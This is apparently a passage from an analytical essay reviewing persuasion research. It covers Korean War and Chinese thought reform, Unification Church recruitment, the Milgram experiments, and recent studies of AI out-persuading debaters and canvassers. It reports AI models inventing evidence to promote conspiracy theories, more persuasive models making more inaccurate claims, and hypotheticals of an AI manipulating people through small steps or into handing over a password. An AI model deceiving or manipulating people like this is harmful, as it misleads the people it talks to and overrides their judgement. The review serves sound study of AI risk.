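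In the permanent camps, food and shelter improved, and the Chinese began breaking up the prisoners' groups. They moved officers and sergeants elsewhere and put low-ranking or cooperative men in charge of squads. They removed any new leaders who emerged and banned any activity they had not organised, including religious services. Informers were so common that a man could not be sure of his best friend. As at Jonestown, the authorities also controlled the mail. They delivered letters that were harmless or contained bad news, and told prisoners who asked about other mail that none had come.

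Prisoners who cooperated got more food, cigarettes and freedom to move about. Those who kept resisting went to separate compounds and did hard labour. Everyone had to attend lectures, which were often crude; one lecturer told American soldiers that very few of them owned cars. But men who disliked the war were open to appeals for peace, and some signed petitions without realising how the Chinese would use them.

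Biderman (1957), in *Communist Attempts to Elicit False Confessions*, sorted the methods used on airmen into eight types. He described their aim as compliance, which does not require a prisoner to believe the confession he signs.

The Chinese tried much harder to change the beliefs of some Western civilians they had arrested in China, especially in a Peking prison. Guards put a newcomer in a cell with several Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform. They shouted at him day and night for weeks or months, and sometimes hit him. If he was in chains, he needed their help to eat. His cellmates demanded a sincere confession but would not tell him what to confess, and they treated every claim of innocence as proof of guilt.

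Schein divides what followed into two phases. In the first, "unfreezing", exhaustion, isolation and humiliation wore down the prisoner's confidence in who he was. In the second, "changing", he noticed that his cellmates meant what they said, grew close to one or two of them and began to judge his past by their standards. A letter home about a trip through farmland now looked to him like economic information for an enemy. He could therefore confess to things he had really done instead of inventing a crime. When he did, his cellmates became friendly and his isolation ended.

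### How many prisoners changed their minds

Estimates of how many American prisoners of war collaborated range from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration. Schein thought these figures were nearly meaningless because the men themselves often could not tell what would count as disloyal. According to Time's *Collaboration in Korea*, Biderman, a sociologist who had studied 235 returned airmen, later argued that officials who wanted stricter army discipline had grossly exaggerated the problem. He told a panel recorded in WNYC's *Symposium on Communist Brainwashing* that no one had complied or resisted completely.

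Collaboration was therefore common, at least in small ways, but Schein found virtually no ideological conversion among these men. The clearest public test came after the armistice, when prisoners could refuse to go home. According to the Korean War Educator, 7,140 Americans were taken prisoner, 4,418 returned and 21 refused, or about one in 200 of those who lived to make the choice. Most of the 21 eventually went back to the United States, according to *Five U.N. soldiers defect to China*, but that is a news photograph's caption and a weak source for what became of them.

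Refusing to go home is an imperfect sign of belief. Anzac Portal's *Other prisoners* puts the number who refused on the communist side at about 22,600, and *Introduction for The Hijacked War* describes ships taking roughly 14,000 former Chinese prisoners to Taiwan. The first figure is about a thousand times the number of Americans who refused, but that ratio doesn't measure how much better the United Nations camps were at persuasion. Men may have feared punishment at home or other prisoners in the camp, and some had probably never supported the government they fought for. The 21 Americans could have had mixed motives too.

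The civilians in China faced stronger pressure, and more of them changed, at least for a time. Schein estimated that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process, and lasting conversion was rare even among them. Some took back their confessions as soon as they were free. Several who had seemed converted when they reached Hong Kong later wondered how they could have believed such things, while others wavered for years. A few still believed they had been guilty.

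The psychiatrist Robert Lifton gives the best evidence on how long the beliefs lasted in *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism*. He interviewed 25 Western civilians in Hong Kong, usually within days or weeks of their release. About half were missionaries. He followed up many of them three or four years later. Only one, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon, was still a convert, and Lifton had heard of only one or two more among scores of other cases. Most of the 25 had become harsher critics of Communism than they had been before their arrest.

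Father Simon kept his new beliefs although all his colleagues disagreed with him, so such a conversion can survive without support. Lifton thought Simon had been unusually prone to guilt and had a history of throwing himself wholly into one cause after another. But Lifton reached this explanation after the conversion, and such explanations are easier to find in hindsight than to use for prediction. He also warned that people who rejected the doctrine had not necessarily recovered. One priest who gave confident lectures about his imprisonment admitted that he had thought about suicide for months. Many also said they had come out more sensitive to other people's feelings.

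In China itself, it was harder to tell what people believed. Lifton interviewed a former student, Hu, who had spent months in a "revolutionary university", where students had to write long confessions and denounce their fathers. Hu fled to Hong Kong, and most of Lifton's other Chinese interviewees were also refugees, so they were more likely than average to have rejected the programme. Yet even Hu said that at the time he couldn't tell which of the ideas he believed. Schein saw "massive conformity" across the country but also signs that it was shallow, including a burst of criticism as soon as Mao invited it. Shallow conformity may still be enough for a government that only needs people to stop objecting.

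### From a weekend workshop to membership two years later

In the 1970s, many parents in Western countries accused the Unification Church, which Sun Myung Moon had founded in South Korea, of brainwashing their children. The sociologist Eileen Barker set out to test this in Britain. In *Stepping out of the Ivory Tower*, Barker (2011) recalls that it took about two years to get access on her own terms, including independent funding and a complete list of British members. She chose members at random for interviews that usually lasted eight hours or more, and she lived in the Church's centres for days or weeks at a time. British Religion in Numbers lists questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who had attended workshops and 1,621 who had applied to attend.

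At a workshop, guests spent at least a weekend with members, heard lectures and got a lot of attention. According to The Spectator's (1984) review of Barker's book, members never left a guest alone and showered guests with compliments. Someone in Liverpool told Barker that she had a beautiful nose, and in San Francisco she received a rose as "beautiful person of the weekend".

Barker (1984), in *The making of a moonie*, followed about 1,000 people who attended a residential workshop run by the Unification Church in 1979. About 900 had nothing more to do with the Church. About 80 joined for more than a week (or 100, going by The Spectator's figure), and just under 40 were still members two years later. These figures are strong evidence against the idea that the Church had an irresistible technique, and they suggest that members in Britain could usually leave.

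Critics of the movement have replied that 4% is a lot. At the evangelist Billy Graham's rallies, only about 1% of the audience came forward, and they then went back to their families and jobs, while many Unification recruits gave theirs up. Both points are right, since a method can fail with almost everyone and still be unusually good at changing lives. The guests had also already agreed to spend a weekend with the Church, so the share would have been much smaller among everyone members approached in the street. But a Californian camp was reputed to recruit more systematically and effectively than the British centres, so Barker's figures may be too low for the movement's most determined recruiters.

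*Psychological induction into the large-group*, an American study, followed guests through a 21-day sequence of workshops. After the first two days 71% dropped out, and in the end 9% joined. Those who stayed past the first weekend felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. But the people who finally joined accepted no more of the creed than those who had dropped out late. The joiners differed in having weaker personal ties outside the Church. About a fifth of the guests therefore felt as close to the group and believed as much of its creed as the joiners did, but still left, perhaps because their outside ties were stronger.

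Recruiters could use this finding by looking for lonely people or by weakening people's ties to others. If a church has to provide beds and companions for 25 guests to gain one lasting member, the expense would limit how many people it could recruit. An AI would avoid that expense, but nobody knows whether it would win over the same share of people.

### Milgram's experiments

Milgram ran his experiments between August 1961 and May 1962, mostly at Yale University. He recruited members of the public for what he said was a study of learning. Each volunteer acted as "teacher" and read a list of word pairs to a "learner", who was an actor. The teacher then tested the learner's memory and, after every wrong answer, had to press the next switch on a machine marked in rising voltages up to 450. The machine gave the learner no shocks, but he acted as if it did. In the best-known versions he sat in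 another room, began to cry out at 150 volts that he wanted to stop, and later went silent. If the teacher hesitated, an experimenter told him that the experiment required him to go on.

Psychiatrists who read the plan for Milgram's experiment expected about one person in a thousand to reach 450 volts. In one of the best-known versions, 26 of 40 (65%) did. *Meta-Milgram* (Haslam, Loughnan and Perry, 2014) collected the results of all 23 versions, several of which textbooks rarely mention. The table shows a selection.

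| What happened in this version | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Another person pressed the switches while the volunteer read the words | 92.5% |
| Two other "teachers", both actors, urged the volunteer to continue | 72.5% |
| The learner mentioned heart trouble | 65% |
| The learner could be heard from the next room, without the extra mention of heart trouble | 62.5% |
| The experiment took place in a shabby office in Bridgeport | 47.5% |
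| The learner sat in the same room | 40% |
| The volunteer held the learner's hand on the shock plate | 30% |
| The experimenter left the room | 22.5% |
| Two experimenters disagreed about whether to go on | 20% |
| The learner was a friend or relative | 15% |
| Two other "teachers" refused to continue | 10% |
| The volunteer chose the voltage | 2.5% |

Across the 21 versions in which going to the end meant obeying, 43.6% of volunteers went to the end. That average does not describe people in general, because it depends on which versions Milgram chose to run. The range is more informative, because the volunteers came from the same area in the same year, yet small changes in the setting moved the result from nearly everyone to nearly no one. Only 2.5% went to the end when left to decide for themselves, which shows that very few of these people would have hurt the learner badly without being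 told to.

Most versions had only 40 volunteers, and some had 20, so chance can explain the smaller differences. When Milgram repeated the heart-trouble version with different actors, 50% went to the end instead of 65%. Haslam and colleagues therefore analysed all the versions together and found eight factors that mattered, including the experimenter's distance, how directly he gave orders and whether other teachers refused.

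Ethical rules later made a full repeat impossible, so Burger (2009), in *Replicating Milgram*, stopped at 150 volts, where the learner first protests. In Milgram's heart-trouble version, 82.5% had continued past that point, and 79% of those had gone to the end. Burger tested 70 adults, and 70% were ready to continue, although he had told them repeatedly that they could stop, according to Discover's *In Repeat of Milgram's Electric Shock Experiment, People Still Pull the Lever*. Medical Xpress' *Replicating Milgram* (2008) reports that the difference from Milgram's result was small enough to be chance. If 79% of those ready to continue had also gone to the end, about 55% of all Burger's volunteers would have reached 450 volts.

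Unlike Milgram, Burger found that volunteers who watched someone else refuse were no more likely to refuse themselves. Burger used one refuser where Milgram had used two, and he could not observe refusals that would have come after 150 volts. Still, his result is a reason not to rely too heavily on the 10% in Milgram's version.

### Why the volunteers went on

Gina Perry, a psychologist who has studied Milgram's archive at Yale, argues that many volunteers doubted the shocks were real. She also found that the experimenter often departed from the four set phrases he was supposed to use when people hesitated. Both criticisms weaken the headline figure. Someone who suspects a trick and plays along has not shown that he would hurt a stranger, and an experimenter who keeps arguing applies more pressure than Milgram reported.

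Doubt could explain part of the pattern in the table. Volunteers could more easily disbelieve a learner behind a wall than one whose hand they were holding, and more of them went to the end when he was behind the wall. But doubt cannot easily explain why so few went to the end when the experimenter left the room. A volunteer who was sure that nobody was getting hurt had little reason to stop because the experimenter had gone. So some of the 65% were probably playing along, but it is unlikely that all were.

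Milgram argued that people under authority enter an "agentic state", in which they see themselves as carrying out someone else's wishes and stop feeling responsible. *Participant concerns for the Learner in a Virtual Reality replication* describes this account as increasingly unconvincing. A general tendency to hand over responsibility doesn't by itself explain why the same kind of order worked so much better in some versions of the experiment than in others.

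Alexander Haslam (not the Haslam who collected the results) and Stephen Reicher think the volunteers were helping with something they believed in. On their account, called "engaged followership", people continued because they identified with the experimenter and with science, and refused when they identified more with the learner. *Engaged followership and toxic science* cites an analysis of interviews in which 11 of 46 volunteers said, without prompting, that they gave the shocks because the experiment was important. It also points to lower obedience in Bridgeport, away from Yale, and in a version where the person in charge had no academic post.

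This evidence is suggestive but thin. Three quarters of the interviewed volunteers did not mention the experiment's importance, and those who did may have been looking for a respectable excuse. With 40 people in each group, a gap like the one between 65% and Bridgeport's 47.5% would arise by chance about one time in nine. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry did not find that the setting mattered. In the version without an academic in charge, it seems that the experimenter had also left the room and nobody had given the volunteer a direct order, so several things had changed at once.

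Other explanations don't require a belief in science. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner*, a 2025 study, lists several: people dislike openly defying someone in charge, the volunteers had no time to prepare for an unexpected role, and people tend to finish what they have started. These could all operate together, and they could also influence a volunteer who thought the experiment mattered. Evidence that a cause is bad should help people resist if they obey because they trust it, but people who go on because they can't find a polite way to quit need an easy way out.

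### Resisting a belief and resisting an instruction

People resisted new beliefs far better than they resisted instructions. One reason is that a belief has to last. A prisoner who came to accept his captors' view of the world went home to friends and newspapers that contradicted it. To get a signature, a captor needed the prisoner to comply for only a few seconds, at a time the captor chose. An internal CIA memo made the same distinction. Its writer found little scientific evidence for brainwashing but thought that almost anyone could be forced, given time, to make a false statement, as long as the person did not have to keep up the lie for long.

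Epistemic vigilance also protects beliefs better than actions. Milgram's volunteers only had to believe that a scientist at a famous university knew what he was doing, which is normally a sensible assumption. Milgram had made each shock only slightly stronger than the last, so there was no obvious place to stop, and anyone who did stop had to explain why the previous shock had been acceptable. The captors in Korea also controlled the situation, by making it dangerous for prisoners to talk to friends. Schein thought much of the collaboration came from bad judgement by men who had nobody to ask for advice.

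An AI could likewise get people to act through a series of small, reasonable-looking steps, without changing what they believed. But it would lack some of Milgram's advantages, such as an experimenter in the room. Only 22.5% of volunteers went to the end when the experimenter left and gave them a phone number, and 37.5% did when he left recorded instructions. An AI might have more influence than these figures suggest because, unlike a recording, it could answer every doubt immediately. The volunteers also believed they were hurting a stranger, during a single visit to a laboratory, so their obedience is poor evidence that people would follow instructions to ruin themselves, especially if they had a night to think or a friend to call.

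## AI against debaters and canvassers

Experiments that compare AI with human persuaders come closer than any of the historical cases to measuring the effect of words without other pressure. Both persuaders usually have only a chat window, and the listener can leave, whereas Milgram's experimenter had a laboratory, a famous university behind him and the authority to tell volunteers to go on. In the experiment with the strongest human opponents so far, AI beat champion debaters and professional fundraisers.

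### Earlier contests

Early systems lost to good human speakers. In 2019, IBM's Project Debater argued for preschool subsidies against Harish Natarajan, a former European debating champion, who won over more of the audience. Language models later caught up. *This House Debates AI* reports 100 debates between Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. But outside raters decided who won, and they could rate an argument highly without being persuaded by it.

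*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies that compared AI with human persuaders, with 17,422 participants in total. The average difference was negligible, at 0.02 standard deviations; researchers usually call a difference of 0.2 small. But the search for studies ended in May 2025, and five of the twelve comparisons used GPT-3 or GPT-3.5. In seven, the AI wrote a single message and could not answer objections. The results also varied far more between studies than chance would explain. The average is therefore a fair summary of older systems, but a poor guide to newer ones that hold conversations.

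AI was already more persuasive than humans in one of the seven studies. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which people took a ten-question quiz while a partner argued for one of two answers. Quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and human persuaders could earn money when quiz takers chose the answer they argued for. Quiz takers chose the persuader's answer 67.5% of the time when the persuader was Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, compared with 59.9% when it was a human. Claude became less persuasive as the quiz went on, but the humans did not.

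### Champions, canvassers and cash prizes

Those human persuaders had a reason to try hard, but they were not experts. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the 2026 study discussed earlier, Hackenburg and colleagues tested newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI against much stronger opponents. They ran four preregistered experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 listeners.

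Three of the experiments measured opinions on ten British policy proposals, each with a stated drawback, such as raising the state pension age even if more people in demanding jobs have to work into their late sixties, or keeping the monarchy even if it costs taxpayers money. A typical conversation lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell listeners whether they were talking to a person or an AI. They told the AI to rely on information, because an earlier study had found that this worked best.

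| Persuaders | Pay and preparation | Their effect (pp) | AI's lead, pooled (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary volunteers | £12 an hour and £10 for the best tenth; no preparation | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 winners of a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, bonuses and prizes of up to £1,000; four days' notice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour, bonuses and the same prizes; three weeks' notice and about eight paid hours of research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
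| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour and the same prizes; a week's notice | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The tournament winners were the best of 1,154 people who competed over three weeks. All the debaters had reached at least the semi-final of a major international competition, and four had been world champions. The debaters also chose the ten proposals, picking those they expected to argue for most persuasively. The canvassers, who took part in the third experiment, worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

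The leads in the table are pooled estimates, which compare each group with AI's average effect across all three experiments. AI clearly outperformed the debaters by either measure, leading by 4.6 pp in the pooled estimate and by 6.0 pp when the researchers compared the debaters only with the AI models in the same experiment. The same-experiment comparison is more direct, because listeners were randomly assigned to a debater or an AI. The pooled estimate uses more conversations but mixes experiments run at different times.

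No individual did better than AI either. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments. The best, a debater, reached 9.9 pp, while AI averaged 13.9 pp in those experiments. Their method pulls uncertain individual scores towards the group's average, which could understate an exceptional person's effect, but a check without that adjustment led to the same conclusion.

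Ordinary volunteers with no preparation moved listeners by 4.7 percentage points, and debaters with years of experience at the highest level moved them by less than four points more. Great skill seems to give human persuaders only a small advantage in a short chat, though AI's higher score shows that more persuasion was possible.

AI's lead was 8.7 percentage points among people who began fairly opposed to a proposal and 3.7 points among those who already leaned towards it, perhaps partly because the second group had less room to move up the scale. Knowledge of the issue gave a little protection against AI's extra persuasiveness, with a lead of 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little and 5.4 points among those who knew more.

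### Slowing the AI down

AI's most obvious advantage was how much it could write. A debater took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, whereas AI produced 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, researchers tried to close this gap by coaching the debaters and slowing the AI down.

Forty-three debaters came back for two four-hour coaching sessions with a tool built around the AI that had beaten them. They could talk to it, read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the listener, and see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations. Afterwards they wrote longer messages and made 54% more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 pp, which could easily be chance. AI was still 4.1 pp ahead of them in that experiment. The comparable figure from the first experiment is its per-study lead of 6.0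 pp. Using the pooled lead of 4.6 pp instead would understate how much the gap narrowed.

The researchers then limited some of the AI models to human speed and length, about 92 seconds and 55 words per message. With these limits, the AI was as persuasive as the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 percentage points and a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. There was no sign that it chose its words better than the best-prepared people did. AI was a superhuman persuader in these experiments apparently because it could say much more in the same time.

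Hackenburg and colleagues think persuasiveness depends on how many checkable claims a speaker makes, such as a statement about how many families a benefit rule affects. AI made about 37 of these claims per conversation at full speed, or two to three a minute, and about 12 when slowed down. Across thirteen groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how much listeners changed their views. After the researchers adjusted for the number of claims, AI and humans no longer differed clearly in persuasiveness.

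The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. The number of accurate claims explained only 75% of the variation in persuasiveness, less than the total number of claims did. A listener has about 23 seconds to check each claim before the next one arrives. Epistemic vigilance also doesn't help much with subjects most people know little about, such as the finances of the state pension.

The evidence is weaker for two other explanations. Liu and colleagues suggested that AI persuades by sounding more certain than people do, but in the newer experiments AI used fewer emphatic words than the humans, and adjusting for such language did not reduce its lead. AI also led by 6.0 pp in the conversations where the humans said they had relied more on stories, listening or the other person's values. These were most of the humans' conversations, so they probably didn't lose because they chose to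 rely on facts, where a machine has the advantage.

The evidence for the claim-counting explanation is strong but not conclusive, because slowing the AI down changed more than the number of claims. Listeners had to wait a minute and a half for each reply, and they rated the conversation as less enjoyable, although their ratings of the arguments' strength and of how much they had learned fell about twice as much. The AI was also still instructed to rely on information, which may suit long messages better than short ones. A slow AI with a different strategy might have beaten the debaters.

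It is also unclear why making more claims would persuade people more. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to include the one argument that matters to a particular listener. Or people might take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing its contents. If people are responding to the length of the list, asking the persuader for its single best argument might be a useful defence. It would help less if one well-matched argument is what persuades each listener, because an AI could learn which argument to offer.

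### What made models more persuasive, and less accurate

The idea that information drives persuasion came from the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, who tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults in conversations about 707 political issues. They varied the models and their instructions separately, so they could estimate how much each change added to persuasion.

| Change | Added effect (pp) |
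|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| A newer version of GPT-4o instead of one from seven months earlier | 3.5 |
| Choosing the most promising of at least 12 draft replies, in open models | 2.3 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence, compared with just telling it to be persuasive | 2.3 |
| Tailoring the conversation to the listener | 0.4 |

The researchers tried three methods of tailoring messages to each listener, and none increased the effect by more than a point. This is evidence against the second premise of the argument for superhuman persuasion, that an AI gains a great deal by fitting its words to each person. But the models had only the listener's starting opinion, a short explanation of it and, in some versions, nine facts such as age and party. An assistant with access to years of someone's messages would have far more information, and nobody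 has measured how persuasive it would be.

In ten-minute political chats, greater model size alone brought modest gains in persuasion. If the trend continued, a model trained with a hundred times as much computing power as the largest in the study would gain about 3.2 points. That is less than the difference between two versions of GPT-4o that were probably the same size and differed in their later training. The trend may not hold for a superintelligence, which might persuade in ways that none of these models used.

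Training can make a small model about as persuasive as a larger one. The researchers trained a second model on more than 56,000 earlier conversations to predict which of several draft replies would change a listener's mind most. Using it to choose replies raised a small open model's persuasive effect from about 6 pp to about 9 pp, roughly level with the older version of GPT-4o. Someone who wanted a persuasive AI would therefore not need one of the largest systems or its owner's permission.

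More persuasive models tended to be less accurate. An AI fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims in the study as more accurate than not. But when the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. They estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move people by 15.9 percentage points, or by 26.5 points if they had started out opposed. With that combination, almost 30% of the claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

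The false claims look more like a side effect than the source of the persuasion, since a model that researchers told to make things up was no more convincing. A model pushed to produce facts may run out of accurate ones. A company that rewards a model for changing people's minds could therefore make it less truthful without meaning to.

### Asking for a pound

The fourth experiment in the 2026 study measured donations. Listeners received a £1 bonus and talked for about ten minutes with an AI or a canvasser, or had an unrelated control conversation. They could then give any part of the bonus to Save the Children, for which the canvassers' firm had raised £824,297 between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer in the earlier experiments, and its instructions were to explain concretely what a donation achieves.

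Compared with the control group, canvassers increased donations by an average of 6.6 pence per listener and AI increased them by 21.3 pence. AI's lead was therefore 14.7 pence, or 14.7 percentage points of the bonus. Clark gives the lead as 10.8 points because his newsletter describes an earlier version of the study. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 points higher with AI than with canvassers, and much of AI's lead in average donations came from donors giving more.

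The canvassers may have been at a disadvantage, because typing to a stranger differs from talking to one. There were also only 18 of them, all from one firm. Still, participants rated the AI as more empathetic, more enjoyable to talk to and better informed. These ratings may partly reflect a general feeling of having been convinced, but they don't support the idea that people found the AI cold and gave money only because of its facts.

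The number of claims may not explain this result, because in the petition experiments facts were better at changing minds than at getting people to sign. Hackenburg and colleagues got more signatures when the AI helped people plan when and how to act, or led them from small commitments to larger ones. The donation experiment did not include a slowed-down AI, so nobody knows whether the canvassers would have matched one.

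The size of the effect also depends on the request. In the first petition experiment, AI raised donations to the organisations behind the petitions by only 4.9% of the bonus. When the bonus was between £2 and £4, the average increase was 12 pence. This is a good reason not to assume that the 21 pence in the later experiment would scale up to £21 out of £100. However, the experiments used different models, causes and instructions, so they don't test whether AI's influence shrinks as sums grow.

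### How much was left months later

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted their listeners again, and 2,782 people from the three opinion experiments rated the proposals a second time, five to ten months after their conversations.

| Effect on opinions (pp) | Just after the conversation | Five to ten months later |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 | 1.9 |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 | 0.4 |

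AI's remaining effect of 1.9 pp is probably real, but it could be as small as 0.4 pp or as large as 3.3 pp, so anywhere from almost none to a quarter of the initial effect may have lasted. The human persuaders' effect was no longer distinguishable from zero. AI still led them by 1.5 pp, a difference that would be hard to notice in any one person.

The follow-up was not preregistered, and people who come back after ten months may differ from those who don't. But listeners who had talked to an AI were as likely to return as those who had talked to a human, and AI's remaining lead held up when the researchers checked whether dropouts could explain it. The result is also consistent with the 2025 study, which found a smaller loss after one month.

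The donation effect apparently did not last. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave the listeners in the fourth experiment a new £1 bonus and the same choice. Neither those who had talked to an AI nor those who had talked to a canvasser gave detectably more than the control group.

This fading matters for mass persuasion because an AI that wanted a population to hold a new belief could not talk to each person once and move on. Like the prisoners who came home from China, the listeners went back to their own friends and news, and most of the effect wore off. The AI would have to keep talking to people or control what else they heard. Claude's success declined over ten quiz questions, which hints that people might become harder to persuade if the AI kept talking to them, at least when they can catch it being wrong.

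Persuasion does not have to last if it only needs to produce one action, such as a prisoner's signature on a confession. The charity kept its money even though the listeners were no more generous a few months later. The fading of persuasion therefore protects people much better against a slow conversion than against a single irreversible act, such as handing over a password, if they can be talked into that act at all.

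### What the experiments leave out

The listeners were volunteers, paid about £12 an hour, who had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger. Many people would never agree to that. Outside an experiment, an AI has to get someone's attention before it can make 37 claims, and that may be harder than persuading them. The long, factual exchanges that worked best are also the ones people are least likely to sit through unpaid.

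Everyone communicated by text, which favored the AI because it writes instantly. The debaters wrote about 34 words a minute, and most people speak several times faster. The researchers also stopped human persuaders from pasting in prepared answers or typing while they waited for a reply. In a spoken conversation, the two sides could deliver facts at a more similar rate, because a listener can follow only one sentence at a time. If AI's lead comes from speed, it should shrink in conversation, though no one has yet tested this with these debaters. Face to face, a human might also gain from being visibly present or holding a position that people respect.

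These experiments compared AI with strangers, and its advantage may not extend to a friend, doctor or priest whom people already trust. Experienced negotiators, salespeople and politicians might also have done better than the groups tested. But an AI could also build trust with someone who uses it every day for a year.

Finally, nobody asked the listeners for anything that would hurt them. A British adult loses nothing by agreeing that museums should return the Parthenon Marbles, and few people have organised their lives around the state pension age. The largest sacrifice in the 2026 study was a pound that the researchers had just given the participant. Someone might give that away after a pleasant conversation and still refuse to give a hundred pounds of their own savings.

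## AI told to mislead, and what protects people

Conspiracy theories are a harder test of persuasion than pension policy, because someone who thinks the US government planned the 9/11 attacks may have defended that belief for years. An experiment published in 2024 suggested that AI could use evidence to shift such beliefs. Many psychologists had held that these beliefs meet an emotional need, such as certainty or control, so evidence would do little to change them. Later experiments tested whether AI could also make people believe conspiracy theories.

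### Talking people out of conspiracy theories

In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo then talked with them for about eight minutes and tried to change their minds by answering that evidence. A control group talked with the AI about something unrelated. On a scale from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true), belief fell 16.8 points more than in the control group in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. In the first experiment, 27% of those who had discussed their theory ended up below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group.

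The effect had not measurably faded ten days or two months after the conversation. In the studies of policy opinions, by contrast, most of AI's effect wore off within months. Facts may last better than opinions. Someone who has learned that steel weakens long before it melts can still use that fact against a 9/11 theory two months later, whereas a view about pensions depends on priorities that friends and journalists keep arguing about. The comparison is loose, though, because the studies used different models and the conspiracy study stopped at two months.

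Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, as the psychologist Robbie Sutton pointed out in Science News' *Talking to a chatbot may weaken someone’s belief in conspiracy theories*. The effect was also smaller among people who gave their theory the highest rating for importance to their view of the world. Their belief fell by only 5.8 points.

*Science*, which published the study, later warned readers about errors in it. Phelan reported in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had not screened participants quite as the paper described, and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public data. In September 2026, Costello, Pennycook and Rand released corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the average drop in belief is still about 20%. The figures above come from the original paper, so they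 may be slightly off. More reassuringly, the political scientist Brendan Nyhan told Retraction Watch, in *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, that he and his students had reproduced the results in two experiments of their own.

Old conspiracy theories are fairly easy for an AI to rebut, because it can draw on decades of rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested new ones. New Atlas' *Purpose-built chatbot debunks conspiracy theories* describes two experiments with 1,514 Americans, one just after the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and one after the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The participants, who all suspected a conspiracy, talked to a chatbot about it, read a fact sheet, or discussed whether cats or dogs make better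 companions. The chatbot reduced belief even though investigators still knew little, partly by admitting what nobody knew yet. A method that worked only on old theories would come too late to stop a rumour from setting off a riot or a massacre, because such a rumour is still new when it does its damage.

### Arguing for the conspiracy

The AI in these experiments mostly argued against false claims, so it may have succeeded because it had better evidence. Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, which reports four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, rating it between 25 and 75 on the same scale. An AI then argued for or against it, and in three of the experiments the researchers allowed the AI to invent evidence. Fact-checking software rated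 91% of the theories as false, so an AI that argued for one was nearly always misleading the participant.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed. Arguing against the theory lowered belief by 12.1 points, and arguing for it raised belief by 13.6 points. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The second experiment used the ordinary GPT-4o, whose safeguards made almost no difference. It tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations and raised belief by 11.9 points. There was no control group, but earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who talked to an AI about something else.

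One participant gave a rating of 49 to the claim that the government spreads "chemtrails" from aircraft to control behaviour. After GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, the rating rose to 99, and the participant wrote that people needed to stand up to those in power. The rating fell to 10 after a second conversation, in which GPT-4o corrected the false claims. This was an extreme case, and the typical participant's rating moved much less.

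Very large changes were more common when the AI argued against a theory. In the first experiment, belief fell by 40 points or more for 16% of those participants, and rose by that much for 7% of those whom the AI encouraged to believe. Costello and colleagues think the truth may have an advantage when people change their minds completely. But some of the gap may be because participants started at 55 on average, which left more room to fall than to rise. Someone who started at 65, for example, could not have risen by 40 points.

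In the first two experiments, people rated the misleading AI's arguments as stronger, said it had told them more that was new and found it less adversarial than the AI that argued against their theory. Trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a misleading conversation and by 0.37 after a corrective one, a small difference. The paper is also inconsistent about the ratings. When it combines conversations from all four experiments, it reports higher ratings for the AI that argued against the theory. The safer conclusion is that people could not tell from the conversation whether the AI was misleading them, much as listeners in the policy debates failed to notice inaccurate claims.

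People who trusted AI more at the start moved further in either direction. Frequent AI users moved less, perhaps because they had caught it making mistakes. Politics, age and religion made no reliable difference, and education helped only slightly. Even among the quarter of participants who were hardest to move, the side the AI took made an average difference of 17.5 points.

These participants were already unsure about the theories, which they had picked because they found them half plausible. The experiments therefore did not test whether an AI could convince a firm sceptic, which Mercier's work suggests would be much harder. Believing the theories for a few minutes also had no consequences for the participants.

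### Belief did not spread as easily

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After the AI argued against the theory, the share willing to publish a post supporting it fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one opposing it rose by 22.2 points. When the AI argued for the theory, the share willing to promote it rose by at most 8.8 points, which could have been due to chance.

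With most of the models, the two kinds of conversation changed private belief by similar amounts, so people were apparently more careful about what they would say in public than about what they would believe. Costello and colleagues suggest that people feared for their reputations. The Xhosa prophecy reached most of a nation through gossip, but an AI whose converts kept quiet would have to persuade each person itself. The posts were imaginary, though, and people talk more freely to a sister or a close friend than to the public.

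### Assistants with hidden aims

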